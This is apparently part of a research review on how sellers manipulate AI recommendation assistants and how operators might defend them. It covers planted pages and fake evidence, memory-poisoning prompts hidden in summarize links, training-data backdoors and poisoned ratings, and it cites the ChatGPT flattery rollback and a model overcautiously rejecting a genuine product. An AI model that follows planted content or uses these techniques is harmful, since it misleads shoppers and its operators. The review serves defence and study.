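The best of the five remedies tested was to make the model check important claims against supporting and conflicting sources before ranking anything. With Qwen, this cut how often the promoted product ranked in the top three from 78.3 to 39.1 percent, still far above the 8.1 percent with truthful text. Telling the models to ignore commands inside the sources changed little, because most of the manipulation consisted of claims rather than commands. Asking for reasons and citations worsened the results with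 Qwen and Devstral, since a model can cite a misleading page as easily as a sound one.

Wen and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models. E-GEO suggests that some of those are more resistant to overt manipulation, but that does not show whether they would also detect a missing caveat.

### When every brand optimizes

In these experiments, only one seller optimizes its content. Chu and Hou studied what happens when competitors do the same. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a well-known brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients were identical, the models recommended the known brand in all 670 trials. This preference came from the brand name alone, through what the models had learned about brands in training.

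Chu and Hou estimate that in head-to-head comparisons, the unknown brand needed a customer rating only 0.075 stars higher to have an even chance against the known brand. This is an average across models, and they differed widely. With the smallest rating advantage tested, the unknown brand won 92 percent of the time with GPT-4o-mini but only 22 percent with Claude.

Fabricated clinical evidence also overcame the advantage of known brands. The unknown brand won about 4 percent of comparisons when the products were identical and both had neutral descriptions. It won 73.3 percent when its description cited invented clinical support. Chu and Hou estimated that this had the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars or a 15.3 percent price cut. Claims of scarcity raised the figure only to about 12 percent. Exaggeration could also backfire. With Claude, the unknown brand won 55 percent of comparisons using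 the moderate version of the clinical claims and 8.8 percent using the most aggressive version.

Chu and Hou then increased the number of made-up brands that used such claims, while the known brand kept its neutral description. The last column shows the recommendations the known brand lost, divided by the number of brands that optimized.

| Made-up brands that optimize | Known brand's share of recommendations | Average share per optimizing brand |
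|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

Chu and Hou report this as a payoff that falls from 0.802 to 0.007. Both numbers match the last column, so the payoff is a share of recommendations and doesn't account for sales, profit margins or the cost of producing the text. The gain nearly disappears because when every challenger makes the same claim, it no longer sets any of them apart, and the models go back to recommending the familiar brand.

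In 1,414 trials, made-up brands that didn't optimize while others did received no recommendations. Each brand therefore has a reason to optimize, even though the benefit nearly disappears when they all do. Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off. The recommendation shares alone don't quite show this, because the 0.7 percent these brands receive when all of them optimize is still more than the zero they received when nobody did. They are worse off only if optimizing costs more than that gain is worth. The harm to shoppers is clearer, because nine of the ten products are now promoted with false claims and the assistant usually names the same brand as before.

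Chu and Hou describe the competing brands as using legitimate marketing language, but the clinical evidence in the experiment was invented. Real certificates or vague phrases about dermatologists might have a different effect. An operator that verified clinical claims could remove the advantage from brands that invent trials while preserving it for brands that have run them.

A small follow-up experiment added a search step that selected which products the models saw. When the search gave the models all ten products, the results barely changed. When it gave them only five, it left out the known brand every time because the brand's description matched the question poorly, so the models never recommended it. A famous name therefore doesn't help a brand if the assistant doesn't retrieve its page.

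### Evidence from live assistants

In March and April 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues studied retrieval on ten live services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's AI search and the Chinese assistants Doubao, Qwen and Wenxin (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). They put 120 questions to each service and recorded 17,211 citations. Depending on the service, 20.5 to 70.8 percent of the citations went to 20 websites. Many of the popular sites let anyone publish. Of the 22 publishing platforms the team tried, 15 had only low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting.

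Some services cited their owners' websites more often than other services did. Wenxin belongs to Baidu, and 24.4 percent of its citations went to Baidu's sites, 13.7 times those sites' share on the other services. This may be because Baidu finds its own pages easier to index, but it still means that the rules of Baidu's publishing platforms help determine what Wenxin's users read.

Liu and colleagues then published articles about things that do not exist. Within seven days, eight of the ten services cited an invented engineering concept. An invented ergonomic keyboard reached only three services, as did articles with made-up statistics on whether AI will replace junior programmers, a question many people had already written about. The team then tried ten more inventions, including a toy and a bookshop, and at least one service picked up nine of them.

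An invented topic is easy to get into an assistant's answers because the assistant can only cite the one author who has written about it. A seller of real running shoes, by contrast, competes with thousands of pages. The keyboard's weaker result fits this explanation, although the topics also differed in other ways.

Where an article appeared mattered more than the number of articles. For each of five little-known travel destinations, the team put one article on a site that the assistants often cite and a matching one on a site they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site surfaced first every time. The rarely cited site needed at least 20 articles before any assistant cited one, and in the worst case, 40 articles on a self-hosted blog went uncited for a week.

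An AI service can also cite an article without recommending the product it describes. Liu and colleagues planted distinctive names and figures in their articles so that they could recognise the content in an answer. Once a service had begun to cite the keyboard articles, it cited them in 36.4 percent of its answers, but the planted details appeared in only 4.7 percent. Liu and colleagues do not claim that publishing such articles gives a seller reliable control over recommendations. ChatGPT's recommendation of a made-up deodorant shows that the method can work, but it does not show how often.

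### How far laboratory rates overstate a seller's success

A seller's overall success rate is the product of two chances:

chance of a recommendation = chance of retrieval × chance of being chosen once retrieved

CORE's 80.3 percent measures only the chance of being chosen, and under favourable conditions, since the researchers supplied the listing themselves. The keyboard in the field test gives a rough idea of the chance of being both found and chosen. If the test's 1,004 answers were spread evenly over its three topics, about 335 concerned the keyboard, and 31 of those, or 9 percent, cited the team's articles. If a cited product came first four times out of five, as in CORE, the keyboard would have topped about 7 percent of the answers. But the planted details, which included its name, appeared in only 1 to 2 percent, so the assistants can hardly have recommended it more often than that.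 As an estimate of how often they did, the laboratory rate is at least forty times too high.

The keyboard result comes from a single product and may not hold for others, and the articles about it were not tuned to each question as the CORE listings were. In the follow-up, planted details about an invented smart-home device and an invented toy appeared in 17 and 18 percent of answers, respectively, while an invented storage box never appeared. A laboratory rate of 80 percent may therefore be several times or even dozens of times too high for an unknown product on the open web, depending on the product and the service.

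The gap should be narrower for a shopping assistant that searches a fixed catalogue. The seller's listing is already in the catalogue and competes with a limited number of others, so results like those of Bagga and Jin apply more directly.

Low success rates may not deter sellers, because attempts can cost so little that a seller can afford many failures. Liu and colleagues paid a GEO vendor 14 dollars to promote an invented imaging technique. The vendor delivered 13 posts on five websites within 28 minutes, and an hour later Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up details. This was a single purchase, on a subject with no competing pages.

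The effects can also continue after a page is deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted the articles used in their main test after 11 days and continued asking the same questions. Doubao kept citing the invented concept for the remaining four days of the test, and several other services still cited deleted articles occasionally. An operator that finds a deceptive page therefore needs to block it in its own search system, because getting the publisher to delete it may not be enough.

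## Protecting answers from planted content and instructions

An operator that blocks deceptive pages only after somebody reports them will always act late, so it also needs guards against unreported pages. It can apply these when the software chooses sources, when it ranks them, when the model reads them, when the assistant saves something to memory, and just before the answer is sent. Any of these guards can also hurt an honest but little-known seller, because a new brand and an invented one both have little presence on the web.

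### What a planted page can do

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, measured what happens when a search returns planted pages. Their benchmark, FORGE, followed a Chinese television exposé of March 2026, which showed GEO firms using fake reviews to get an invented brand into assistants' top recommendations within hours. For each of 225 products and services in 15 categories, Luo and Chen saved ten pages from a live search. In some of those pages, they replaced the most prominent real brand with a made-up name and left the address, rank and surrounding text unchanged. They gave the pages to twelve models and asked each to recommend five options.

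When the top three pages carried the fake brand, it appeared in 13.3 percent of answers from Gemini 3 Flash and 73.8 percent from Ministral 3, a small model from Mistral. The average was 42.7 percent, and the fake brand came first in more than half of the answers that included it. With the original pages, none of 275 answers included a fake name.

One altered page in the search results could be enough to get a fake product into an AI's answer. Luo and Chen tested this with digital products on six open-weight models, which are published for anyone to run. When the altered page was the top result, the fake product appeared in 27 percent of answers from the two most susceptible models and 2 percent from the two least susceptible. When the same page ranked anywhere from second to tenth, the fake product appeared in only 1 to 4 percent of answers on average.

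The fake brand did best for restaurants, at 82 percent, and worst for phones and computers, at 23 percent. It did worse in categories where different models tended to name the same brands when asked without any pages. A model that learned the main phone makers in training can compare an unfamiliar name with them, but it has probably learned little about restaurants in Shenzhen. In a smaller English test, the categories came out in the same order, but some models' results changed drastically. On smartphones, Gemini 3 Flash went from 7 percent in Chinese to 70 percent in English, so operators should test in the languages their users speak.

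### Choosing which sources to retrieve

An operator can restrict retrieval to approved sources, as a clinical assistant with a licensed library largely does. On the open web, this would also exclude useful content. In the FORGE searches, at least 52 percent of the top-ranked pages were on forums, blogs and other sites where anyone with an account can post. Excluding them would remove the easiest place to plant a fake, but also the genuine customer reviews that a small seller relies on before newspapers write about it.

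Blocking individual sites does less damage. TechStory reports that OpenAI removed fraudulent shops from its search index after they came to light, and that users can report others, but many evidently remain. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked assistants where to buy about 151 brands. Sites that impersonated retailers or sold knockoffs appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57 percent recommended shopping there and 9 percent warned against it. Smaller brands suffered most, so lax source control also harms the small sellers that strict control might shut out.

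The operator can also screen the text of a listing before the model reads it. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied 15 manipulation methods to 729 product descriptions and other texts and tested three filters. One searched for listed promotional words and phrases, another measured perplexity, and the third asked a language model whether the text was meant to influence a ranking or inform a buyer. The perplexity filter caught only the computed strings of characters, which barely improved a product's rank. To compare the other two fairly, the team set the language model to flag 6 percent of unaltered descriptions, the same share as the word list. The table gives the average number of places gained, scaled to a list of ten, when the filters restore every flagged text to its original.

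| Manipulation | No filter | Judging model | Word list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text refined by repeated trials on the ranking model | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Added statistics | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two filters catch different things, so using both helps, though together they flag 10 percent of unaltered descriptions.

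A judge can be accurate in paired comparisons and still make a poor filter. The judging model scored a random combined-style rewrite as more suspicious than a random original 91 percent of the time. But at the setting that wrongly flags 6 percent of originals, it flagged only 31 percent of these rewrites. If 50 of a shop's 1,000 listings used this method, the filter would flag about 16 of them along with 57 honest ones, so nearly four in five of the listings it penalised would be honest.

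The right setting also varies between catalogues. A threshold that flagged 5 percent of honest descriptions in four collections flagged 43 percent in a fifth, although that one held only 30 products. Sellers in an unusual trade could lose out just for describing their goods the way others in their trade do. *SCI-Defense* (2026) tries to prevent such mistakes by giving its judging model examples of ordinary facts, such as one safety certificate or a plain star rating, alongside examples of manipulative uses, such as stacked endorsements. The model scores only persuasion, not whether a claim is true.

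### Giving some sources more weight

The software can move a doubtful page down the list instead of excluding it. Luo and Chen tried this by putting editorial sites first, shops and other commercial sites next, and sites where anyone can post last. Across the six open-weight models, the share of answers containing the fake brand fell from 50.4 to 42.1 percent. The new order removed the brand from 219 answers but introduced it into 106 others, because some altered pages moved up.

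This test may understate what re-ranking can do. The experiment altered the top three pages regardless of site, and Luo and Chen classified only about a third of those pages as being on sites where anyone can post. A real seller would find it much easier to post on such a site than on a newspaper's, so re-ranking would move more of the planted pages down. Re-ranking is also gentler on new sellers than exclusion because the model still receives their pages, though pages far down the list had little influence in FORGE.

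Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, trained ranking software to demote manipulated pages. Their system, GEO Defender, learns from sets of three pages (an original, a version rewritten to attract citations, and another relevant page) to rank the rewritten version below the other two. Some manipulated pages still get through, so the answering model also gets written advice on using sources that another model compiled from earlier successes and failures. Across seven methods of manipulation, the attacks' average success rate fell from 50.3 to 6.2 percent, while the answering model kept 94 percent of its use of legitimate evidence.

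This reduction is much larger than the one achieved by re-ranking by type of site, but the rewritten pages in the experiment kept the facts of the originals. GEO Defender therefore learns to demote a way of writing, and it could demote an honest newcomer who has paid for a clearer page along with the manipulators. The result also does not show how well the system would handle invented test results or omitted flaws, which caused the harm in the experiments of Wen and colleagues.

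### Evidence that contains no instruction

Developers train models to assess retrieved text and ignore any commands in it. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that this now works well against planted instructions but does little against planted evidence. The researchers gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They let the models search repeatedly and replaced up to three search results with pages promoting an invented product or service. Across all attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the invented option, GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8 percent of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4 percent.

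The table shows how often the models recommended the invented option, averaged over all 13.

| Subject | Hidden commands | One fake authority | Three sources that agree | Sources that cite one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.0% | 2.1% | 10.5% | 18.2% |
| Health | 0.7% | 7.0% | 8.4% | 23.1% |
| Law | 0.7% | 23.8% | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| Consumer technology | 0.0% | 23.8% | 38.5% | 65.7% |

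There were only 11 questions per subject, so these gaps might be smaller with other questions. The difference between commands and evidence is harder to dismiss, because it also appeared when both were hidden in the same place. Hidden commands succeeded with Gemini 3 Flash in 2.3 percent of cases. Hidden text that reported a made-up study gave the model no command to refuse, and it succeeded in 18.2 percent.

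Apparent agreement between sources was especially persuasive. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 39 percent with one planted source to 55 percent with two different sources and 77 percent with three, while repeating a single source made almost no difference. Moving the three planted sources down the list had no clear effect either. This differs from FORGE's result for single pages and suggests that re-ranking alone would do little against a coordinated campaign. Chen and colleagues recommend tracing where claims come from and checking whether the sources are independent, but they did not test a system that does so.

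One model's results can vary widely between tests. In FORGE, which changed only a name in otherwise genuine pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included the fake brand in about half of its answers. Chen and colleagues planted newly written promotions, which Sonnet often flagged as possibly coordinated. When Luo and Chen replaced whole pages with synthetic reviews, the share of Sonnet's answers that included the fake brand fell to 24 percent, while every other model's rose. Sonnet seems to be good at detecting promotional writing and much worse at detecting a single false name.

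#### Why scepticism and reasoning did not help

Warning a model about unfamiliar brands can backfire. Luo and Chen added a system prompt telling models to distrust such brands unless several independent sources supported them. The average share of answers containing the fake rose from 43 to 53 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 40 to 84 percent. Luo and Chen think the warning makes models focus on a name they would otherwise have passed over. Another possible reason is that, by the prompt's standard, the fake had more support than many real products. In their data, it appeared in three of the ten pages, while about half of the real brands that the models recommended appeared in fewer than three.

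Part of the rise may also come from how Luo and Chen counted failures. They counted any answer that named the fake brand, and a model told to exclude doubtful brands may well name the ones it excluded. They confirmed that mentions of the fake brand were real recommendations only in the main experiment, which had no sceptical prompt.

Chen and colleagues counted only recommendations, and their longer defensive prompt helped all three models they tested. The recommendation rate fell from 17.4 to 6.1 percent for MiniMax M2.7 and from 31.4 to 24.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. In FORGE, the sceptical prompt had raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 13 to 44 percent. An operator can't assume that a cautious-sounding prompt helps, and should run a paired test of the exact wording on the model it uses.

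Step-by-step reasoning did not protect models either. Luo and Chen tested two models with reasoning on and off. The fake appeared in 56.9 percent of Qwen3.5-9B's answers with reasoning and 38.7 percent without it. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the figures were 80.4 and 71.6 percent. The size of the effect is uncertain because the rates for the same models were only 46 and 73 percent in the main experiment.

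Reasoning can expose a contradiction, but a genuine review with one name changed may not contain any. More reasoning about such a page can produce more arguments for the product. Two models generated the claim that technical forums or review sites often recommended an invented screen protector, although none of the altered pages contained that claim. When models considered the fake brand and rejected it, their reasoning was typically about six times as long as when they recommended it. Perhaps a little reasoning makes models more likely to recommend a fake product while extensive reasoning makes them less likely to, but models may also just write more when they are already inclined to reject it.

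### Keeping sellers out of the memory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant mentions of themselves in AI assistants' memories. Its security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. The companies had hidden the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software makes such buttons easy to add to a website. In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, Schneier (2026) compares the practice to search-engine optimization and expects it to become big business.

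The method exploits links that can open an assistant with a message already written in the user's message box. In these cases, the message contained a request to summarize the page and another to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complied, the second request would stay in its memory long after the user had forgotten clicking the link.

Microsoft showed that companies were attempting this, but not how often they succeeded. It illustrated the method with a fictional website that was saved to an assistant's memory, but gave no figures for how many users had such notes or how much their recommendations changed. It reported that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer occurred in its own assistant, Copilot. A paired test, with and without the saved note, would measure the effect.

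Microsoft's protections include filtering known attack patterns, separating users' instructions from outside content, and letting users see and delete what the assistant remembers. Separation is harder with a link than with a web page, because the link puts the seller's words in the user's own message box. The software should record that a link supplied the message, and save nothing from it until the user has seen and approved the exact note. Retrieved pages need the same rule. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an analysis by the security firm Forcepoint in which hidden page text becomes a stored "fact" that an assistant relies on weeks later.

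Letting users see the assistant's memory mainly helps those who already suspect something, so it can't replace a block on unapproved notes. Microsoft also advises users to ask the assistant why it recommends a product, but a model that can invent forum discussions can also invent a convincing reason. Of these guards, strict memory rules harm small sellers the least, because a customer who likes a little-known shop can still ask the assistant to remember it.

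### Checking the answer before it goes out

The last chance to block a planted product is to filter doubtful products out of the finished answer. Luo and Chen tested two filters. One allowed only brands that the same model had named when it answered without web pages. It removed the fake in 95 percent of cases, but it also removed 68 percent of the real recommendations. The other allowed only brands that appeared in at least four of the ten pages. It removed 90 percent of the fakes and 63 percent of the real recommendations.

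The page-counting filter worked only because the fake appeared in exactly three pages. With the threshold set at three, it caught 2 percent of the fakes and still removed 49 percent of the real recommendations. An operator doesn't know how many pages a seller has planted, and planting a fourth costs the seller very little.

The filter based on the model's own knowledge is harder on new companies than any other guard, because a brand launched after the model's training can't pass it, however good the product. A new brand can pass a page count, but that favours companies that can pay for wide coverage. Either filter would add to the advantage that Chu and Hou found for well-known brands. It would be fairer to use the filters to trigger further checks. If a brand fails, the assistant could look for a company registration, a safety certificate or the maker's official shop, and tell the user if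 it finds none. Neither FORGE nor Chen and colleagues tested this approach.

The model that wrote an answer should not also do the final check on it. On the technology questions, Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of answers from 0 to 1. When models' own answers recommended the invented product, they rated those answers 0.61 on average, while an outside model that had no information about the attack rated the same answers 0.30. The outside model gave an average of 0.75 to answers in which the attack had failed. These averages don't show how many good answers an outside checker would reject. An operator would need to measure that before letting the checker block anything.

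Even without a separate filter, an overly suspicious model can reject genuine products. Chen and colleagues also asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. With no planted pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe in 8 of 10 cases. GPT-5.4-mini made no such mistake, but when the team planted pages about an invented add-on, the model recommended installing the add-on all ten times. Ten cases are too few to rank the two models, but Claude's wrong rejections show why a low rate of recommended fakes is not enough. An operator should include genuine new products in the same test and count how many of them its guards remove.

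## Brand preferences learned in training

Guards on web pages and finished answers do little about a brand preference that the model learned in training. Such a preference is in the model's weights, the internal numbers that the developer adjusts during training, and it can get there in three ways. The model may have read a great deal about the brand in ordinary text. Someone may have deliberately planted promotional text in the training data. Or the people and programs that grade sample answers may have given better marks to answers that name the brand.

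Searching the web does not necessarily correct a learned preference, because the model writes the search queries. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*, read 60 conversations and found that ChatGPT put brand names into its queries before it had fetched a page. The sample is small and informal, and it comes from the marketing trade. But a search for a brand by name mostly returns pages about that brand, so doing this even occasionally would give brands already familiar from training an advantage in retrieval too.

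### Five models and the same few drug names

The best evidence on ordinary exposure is "Large language models show product name convergence in drug recommendations", published in *Nature Health* in October 2026 by a team led by Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University. Wanjek reports that the team created more than 177,000 fictional patient scenarios covering 123 disease-drug pairs. Each scenario specified the active ingredient, so the model only had to choose a product containing it. According to Pace's *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi* (2026), each model had to name three products approved by the US Food and Drug Administration.

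The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) supported the work. JST's joint press release with the university, *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), gives the total as about 880,000 answers. The five models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash and MedGemma (a medical model), OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4. An ingredient had 5.5 approved products on average, yet a single product received 97.5 percent of the first choices. The models also largely agreed on which product that was.

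A model that always picked the cheapest generic would also score 97.5 percent, so that figure alone is not evidence of bias. The problem is that the models tended to prefer brand-name drugs to generics. According to *Будьте осторожны с советами чат-ботов*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал, they chose the most expensive option 74.5 percent of the time, and their choice matched what doctors actually prescribe 29.7 percent of the time. Pace adds that the models tended to neglect recently approved products and those that doctors prescribe most, and sometimes recommended products no longer on sale.

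The team also simulated the cost of replacing the real mix of products with the models' choices. Wanjek reports that pharmacies' annual purchasing costs for the prescriptions analysed would rise by $55.6 million, roughly eleven times the original total. Pace gives the same sum but calls it an increase of "over 1%". They can't both be right, because the original bill would be about $5 million by Wanjek's account and up to $5.6 billion by Pace's. The smaller percentage may come from a rise of about 1,100 percent, since Italian uses the comma as a decimal point and "1,100" would be read as 1.1. JST's description of a marked rise in drug costs also fits Wanjek's version better.

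Either way, the simulation assumes that everybody follows the model's recommendations. But US pharmacists can often dispense a generic when a doctor has prescribed a brand name, and insurers may refuse to pay for the brand. The result is best read as a measure of how expensive the models' brand preferences are, not as a forecast of drug spending.

#### Whether online visibility is the cause

The recommended products tended to rank high in Google searches and to have their own Wikipedia pages, but the data can't separate this association with online visibility from several other things that go with it. The original brand of a drug is usually the most expensive version. It has also usually been on the market longest, so its name appears in more trial reports, textbooks, news stories and advertising. A model trained only on medical journals might well show the same preference.

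The wording of the question may explain part of the result. Many generics have no brand name and go by their ingredient and manufacturer. A model that already has the ingredient and must name a product may take this as a request for a brand name, as a person might. When the team told the models to prioritise cheaper or generic products, the recommendations shifted somewhat in that direction but stayed concentrated on a few products, so the wording apparently doesn't explain all of the tilt.

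The experiment with invented skincare brands in *Incumbent Advantage* comes closer to isolating the effect of the name, because the products were otherwise identical. But it doesn't show which kind of text made the known name attractive. To find that out, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on data that differ only in how often a brand appears, or follow two similar drugs launched at the same time with very different publicity, and the Osaka study did neither.

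Wikipedia may matter more than its size suggests, because developers don't treat all training text equally. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reports that the model went through its Wikipedia text 3.4 times on average and its general web text only 0.44 times. A sentence on Wikipedia therefore counted almost eight times as much as one on an ordinary page. Developers of current models rarely publish such figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the advantage is now.

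### Text planted on purpose

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether planted text could directly produce a brand preference. For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, they trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights and altered up to 0.1 percent of the training text. One of their four attacks made the model favour one product over another in comparisons, for every user. The bias was still measurable after the further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

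For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, a tenth of a percent of the training data is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. A seller would find it hard to publish that much text without anyone noticing, and the amount required seemed to grow with model size.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, challenged that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, the largest with 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones.

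At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents total 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model, or about one in 620,000, and 0.0035 percent of the tokens used to train the model with 600 million weights.

These documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise, rather than to promote a brand. Souly and colleagues chose this effect partly because they could measure it without further training. They also resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of planted examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

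The 250-document result for trigger phrases does not show that 250 articles can make a model prefer a certain running shoe. A trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, so nothing else in the training data contradicts them, whereas a shoe brand already appears in thousands or millions of documents that planted praise has to outweigh or at least add to. The product attack by Zhang and colleagues was closer to what a seller would want, but they did not look for the smallest number of documents that would work on a large model, and that number is unknown. It is probably lower for a product that hardly anyone has written about, for the same reason that an invented concept got into live assistants' answers so easily.

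The effect may also fade with further training. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the switch to German slowly became less reliable. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the planted examples, but they had too few runs to say why. A seller who planted text once could therefore not count on its effect lasting through the rest of a model's training.

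#### When clean data strengthens a hidden effect

Clean data does not always weaken a planted effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where the effect did not appear without clean data. They studied fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples.

In their main experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German produced 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had produced for other users without the instruction. The copy trained on this mixture gave German answers to 72 percent of the test questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the original 5,000 lists for just as long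 had no such effect.

The effect also appeared without number lists. After fine-tuning on 600 examples in which Michael asked for a bird and the answer was an obsolete bird name, the same model wrote like a person from the nineteenth century in 8.1 percent of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples in which answers to other people used current bird names raised this to 71.9 percent.

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the planted examples, the name Michael and the type of task always occur together, so either could be what predicts the odd behaviour. The clean examples contain the same task without the name or the behaviour, which makes the name the better predictor. Their results fit this account. The effect disappeared when they removed the names, and also when they replaced all the clean lists with general instructions.

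In a commercial version, a model might favor one manufacturer only when questions are laid out like a particular hospital's forms. Nobody has shown that this works. Clarke and colleagues studied no brands, used two small language models, and did not test the first and largest stage of training. But operators do fine-tune small models on data from outside suppliers, and some presumably test each delivery before adding it to the rest. The experiments show that a delivery can pass such a test and still change the model once it is combined with the other data. It is safer to test the model trained on the final mixture, with questions in the formats that real users send.

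### Ratings that reward a brand

The people who grade sample answers usually compare two at a time and choose the better one. The developer often trains a second model to predict these choices and then adjusts the assistant towards answers with high predicted ratings. Because the ratings apply to whole answers, the assistant can learn to favour a brand that appears in highly rated answers, even if no rater thought about the brand.

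In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner and colleagues tested deliberate manipulation by adding altered comparisons amounting to 1 to 5 percent of two widely used sets of ratings. Models trained on the altered data mentioned a chosen person or company much more often, and in the tone the researchers wanted. *PoisonBench*, published the same year by Fu and colleagues, ran this kind of test on 21 models, using names that included Tesla and Starbucks. The effect grew with the share of altered ratings, and larger models were not reliably more resistant.

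Other aims require altering more of the ratings. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr in which altering less than about 5 percent of the ratings failed to plant a trigger that would make a model comply with any harmful request. Getting a name into more answers may have taken fewer ratings because it is a more modest goal.

The same tilt can arise without manipulation. Human raters who don't know a subject may choose the answer with the name they recognise. Many developers also use language models as raters, and these have presumably learned the same brand preferences as the models they grade, so replacing people with them would reinforce the tilt.

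Public ratings can also change how a major assistant behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the assistant excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The incident did not involve brands, but it shows that a change in behavior learned from ratings can pass a large developer's tests and reach its users.

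There is no well-documented public case of a seller shifting a major model's recommendations through training data or ratings. The nearest example is a political one from March 2025, when the monitoring company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots often repeated claims from a network of pro-Russian websites that seemed to be written more for machines than for people. The audit did not show how much of this came from training and how much from live searches. A seller's campaign would be at least as hard to identify, since outsiders can't inspect the training data and planted praise looks much like ordinary marketing. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried.

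### Content licences as a lawful route

Publishers can lawfully get their text into a model by licensing it to the developer. OpenAI has signed such agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, News Corp and many others. Several of these agreements cover both training and the display of current articles in answers, with a link to the publisher. Most terms are confidential, but *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported in May 2024 that News Corp's agreement could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

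In a licensing deal, the AI company pays the publisher, whereas in advertising the seller would pay the AI company. Sellers can still have an indirect influence, because they pay some publishers. Dotdash Meredith, which signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024, owned sites such as Investopedia and Verywell and earned part of its income from advertising and from commissions on products that its readers bought. If a publisher's reviews favour products that pay it commission, a model trained on them may learn that bias, even if neither company intended it. Companies that make clinical assistants license articles from medical journals, which also sell advertising to drug companies.

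For recommendations, the more important question is whether a licence makes a publisher more prominent, and there is little public evidence on this. In May 2024 *Adweek* described a leaked presentation in which OpenAI offered partner publishers priority placement and more prominent links in ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that the report contained mischaracterisations and outdated information. No published experiment seems to have compared how often an assistant recommends a publisher's favoured products before and after the publisher signs a licence.

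With a licence, a developer could train on text it would otherwise have to leave out. It could also repeat that text more often than the rest, as OpenAI did with Wikipedia for GPT-3. Good medical articles deserve more weight than forum posts, so extra weight alone is not a sign of capture. But a developer might set the weight according to a contract rather than the text's quality, and outsiders currently have no way to find out.

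### Guards, and how far anyone has tested them

A developer that finds a brand preference in its model needs to know which training text could have caused it. A provenance record lists where each document came from, when the developer collected it, under what terms, and how often it was repeated in training. Such records are often missing. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023, found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over two thirds of them. A record would let a developer train a small model without a suspect source and see whether the preference weakens. No one seems to have published a test that traced a brand preference in a major model this way.

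Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal a document's source, such as a supplier's template, before mixing the document with other data. This would give a model fewer cues to link to a hidden preference, though they have not tested it. Developers can still record each document's source if they keep that record in a file separate from the training text.

A proposed register of paid data deals would add payments to the record. For each licence, it could list who pays whom, whether the text gets extra weight in training or retrieval, and whether the publisher earns commission on products it reviews. Even a confidential register would help an internal reviewer. It would not reveal sellers who publish promotional text for free and wait for developers to collect it.

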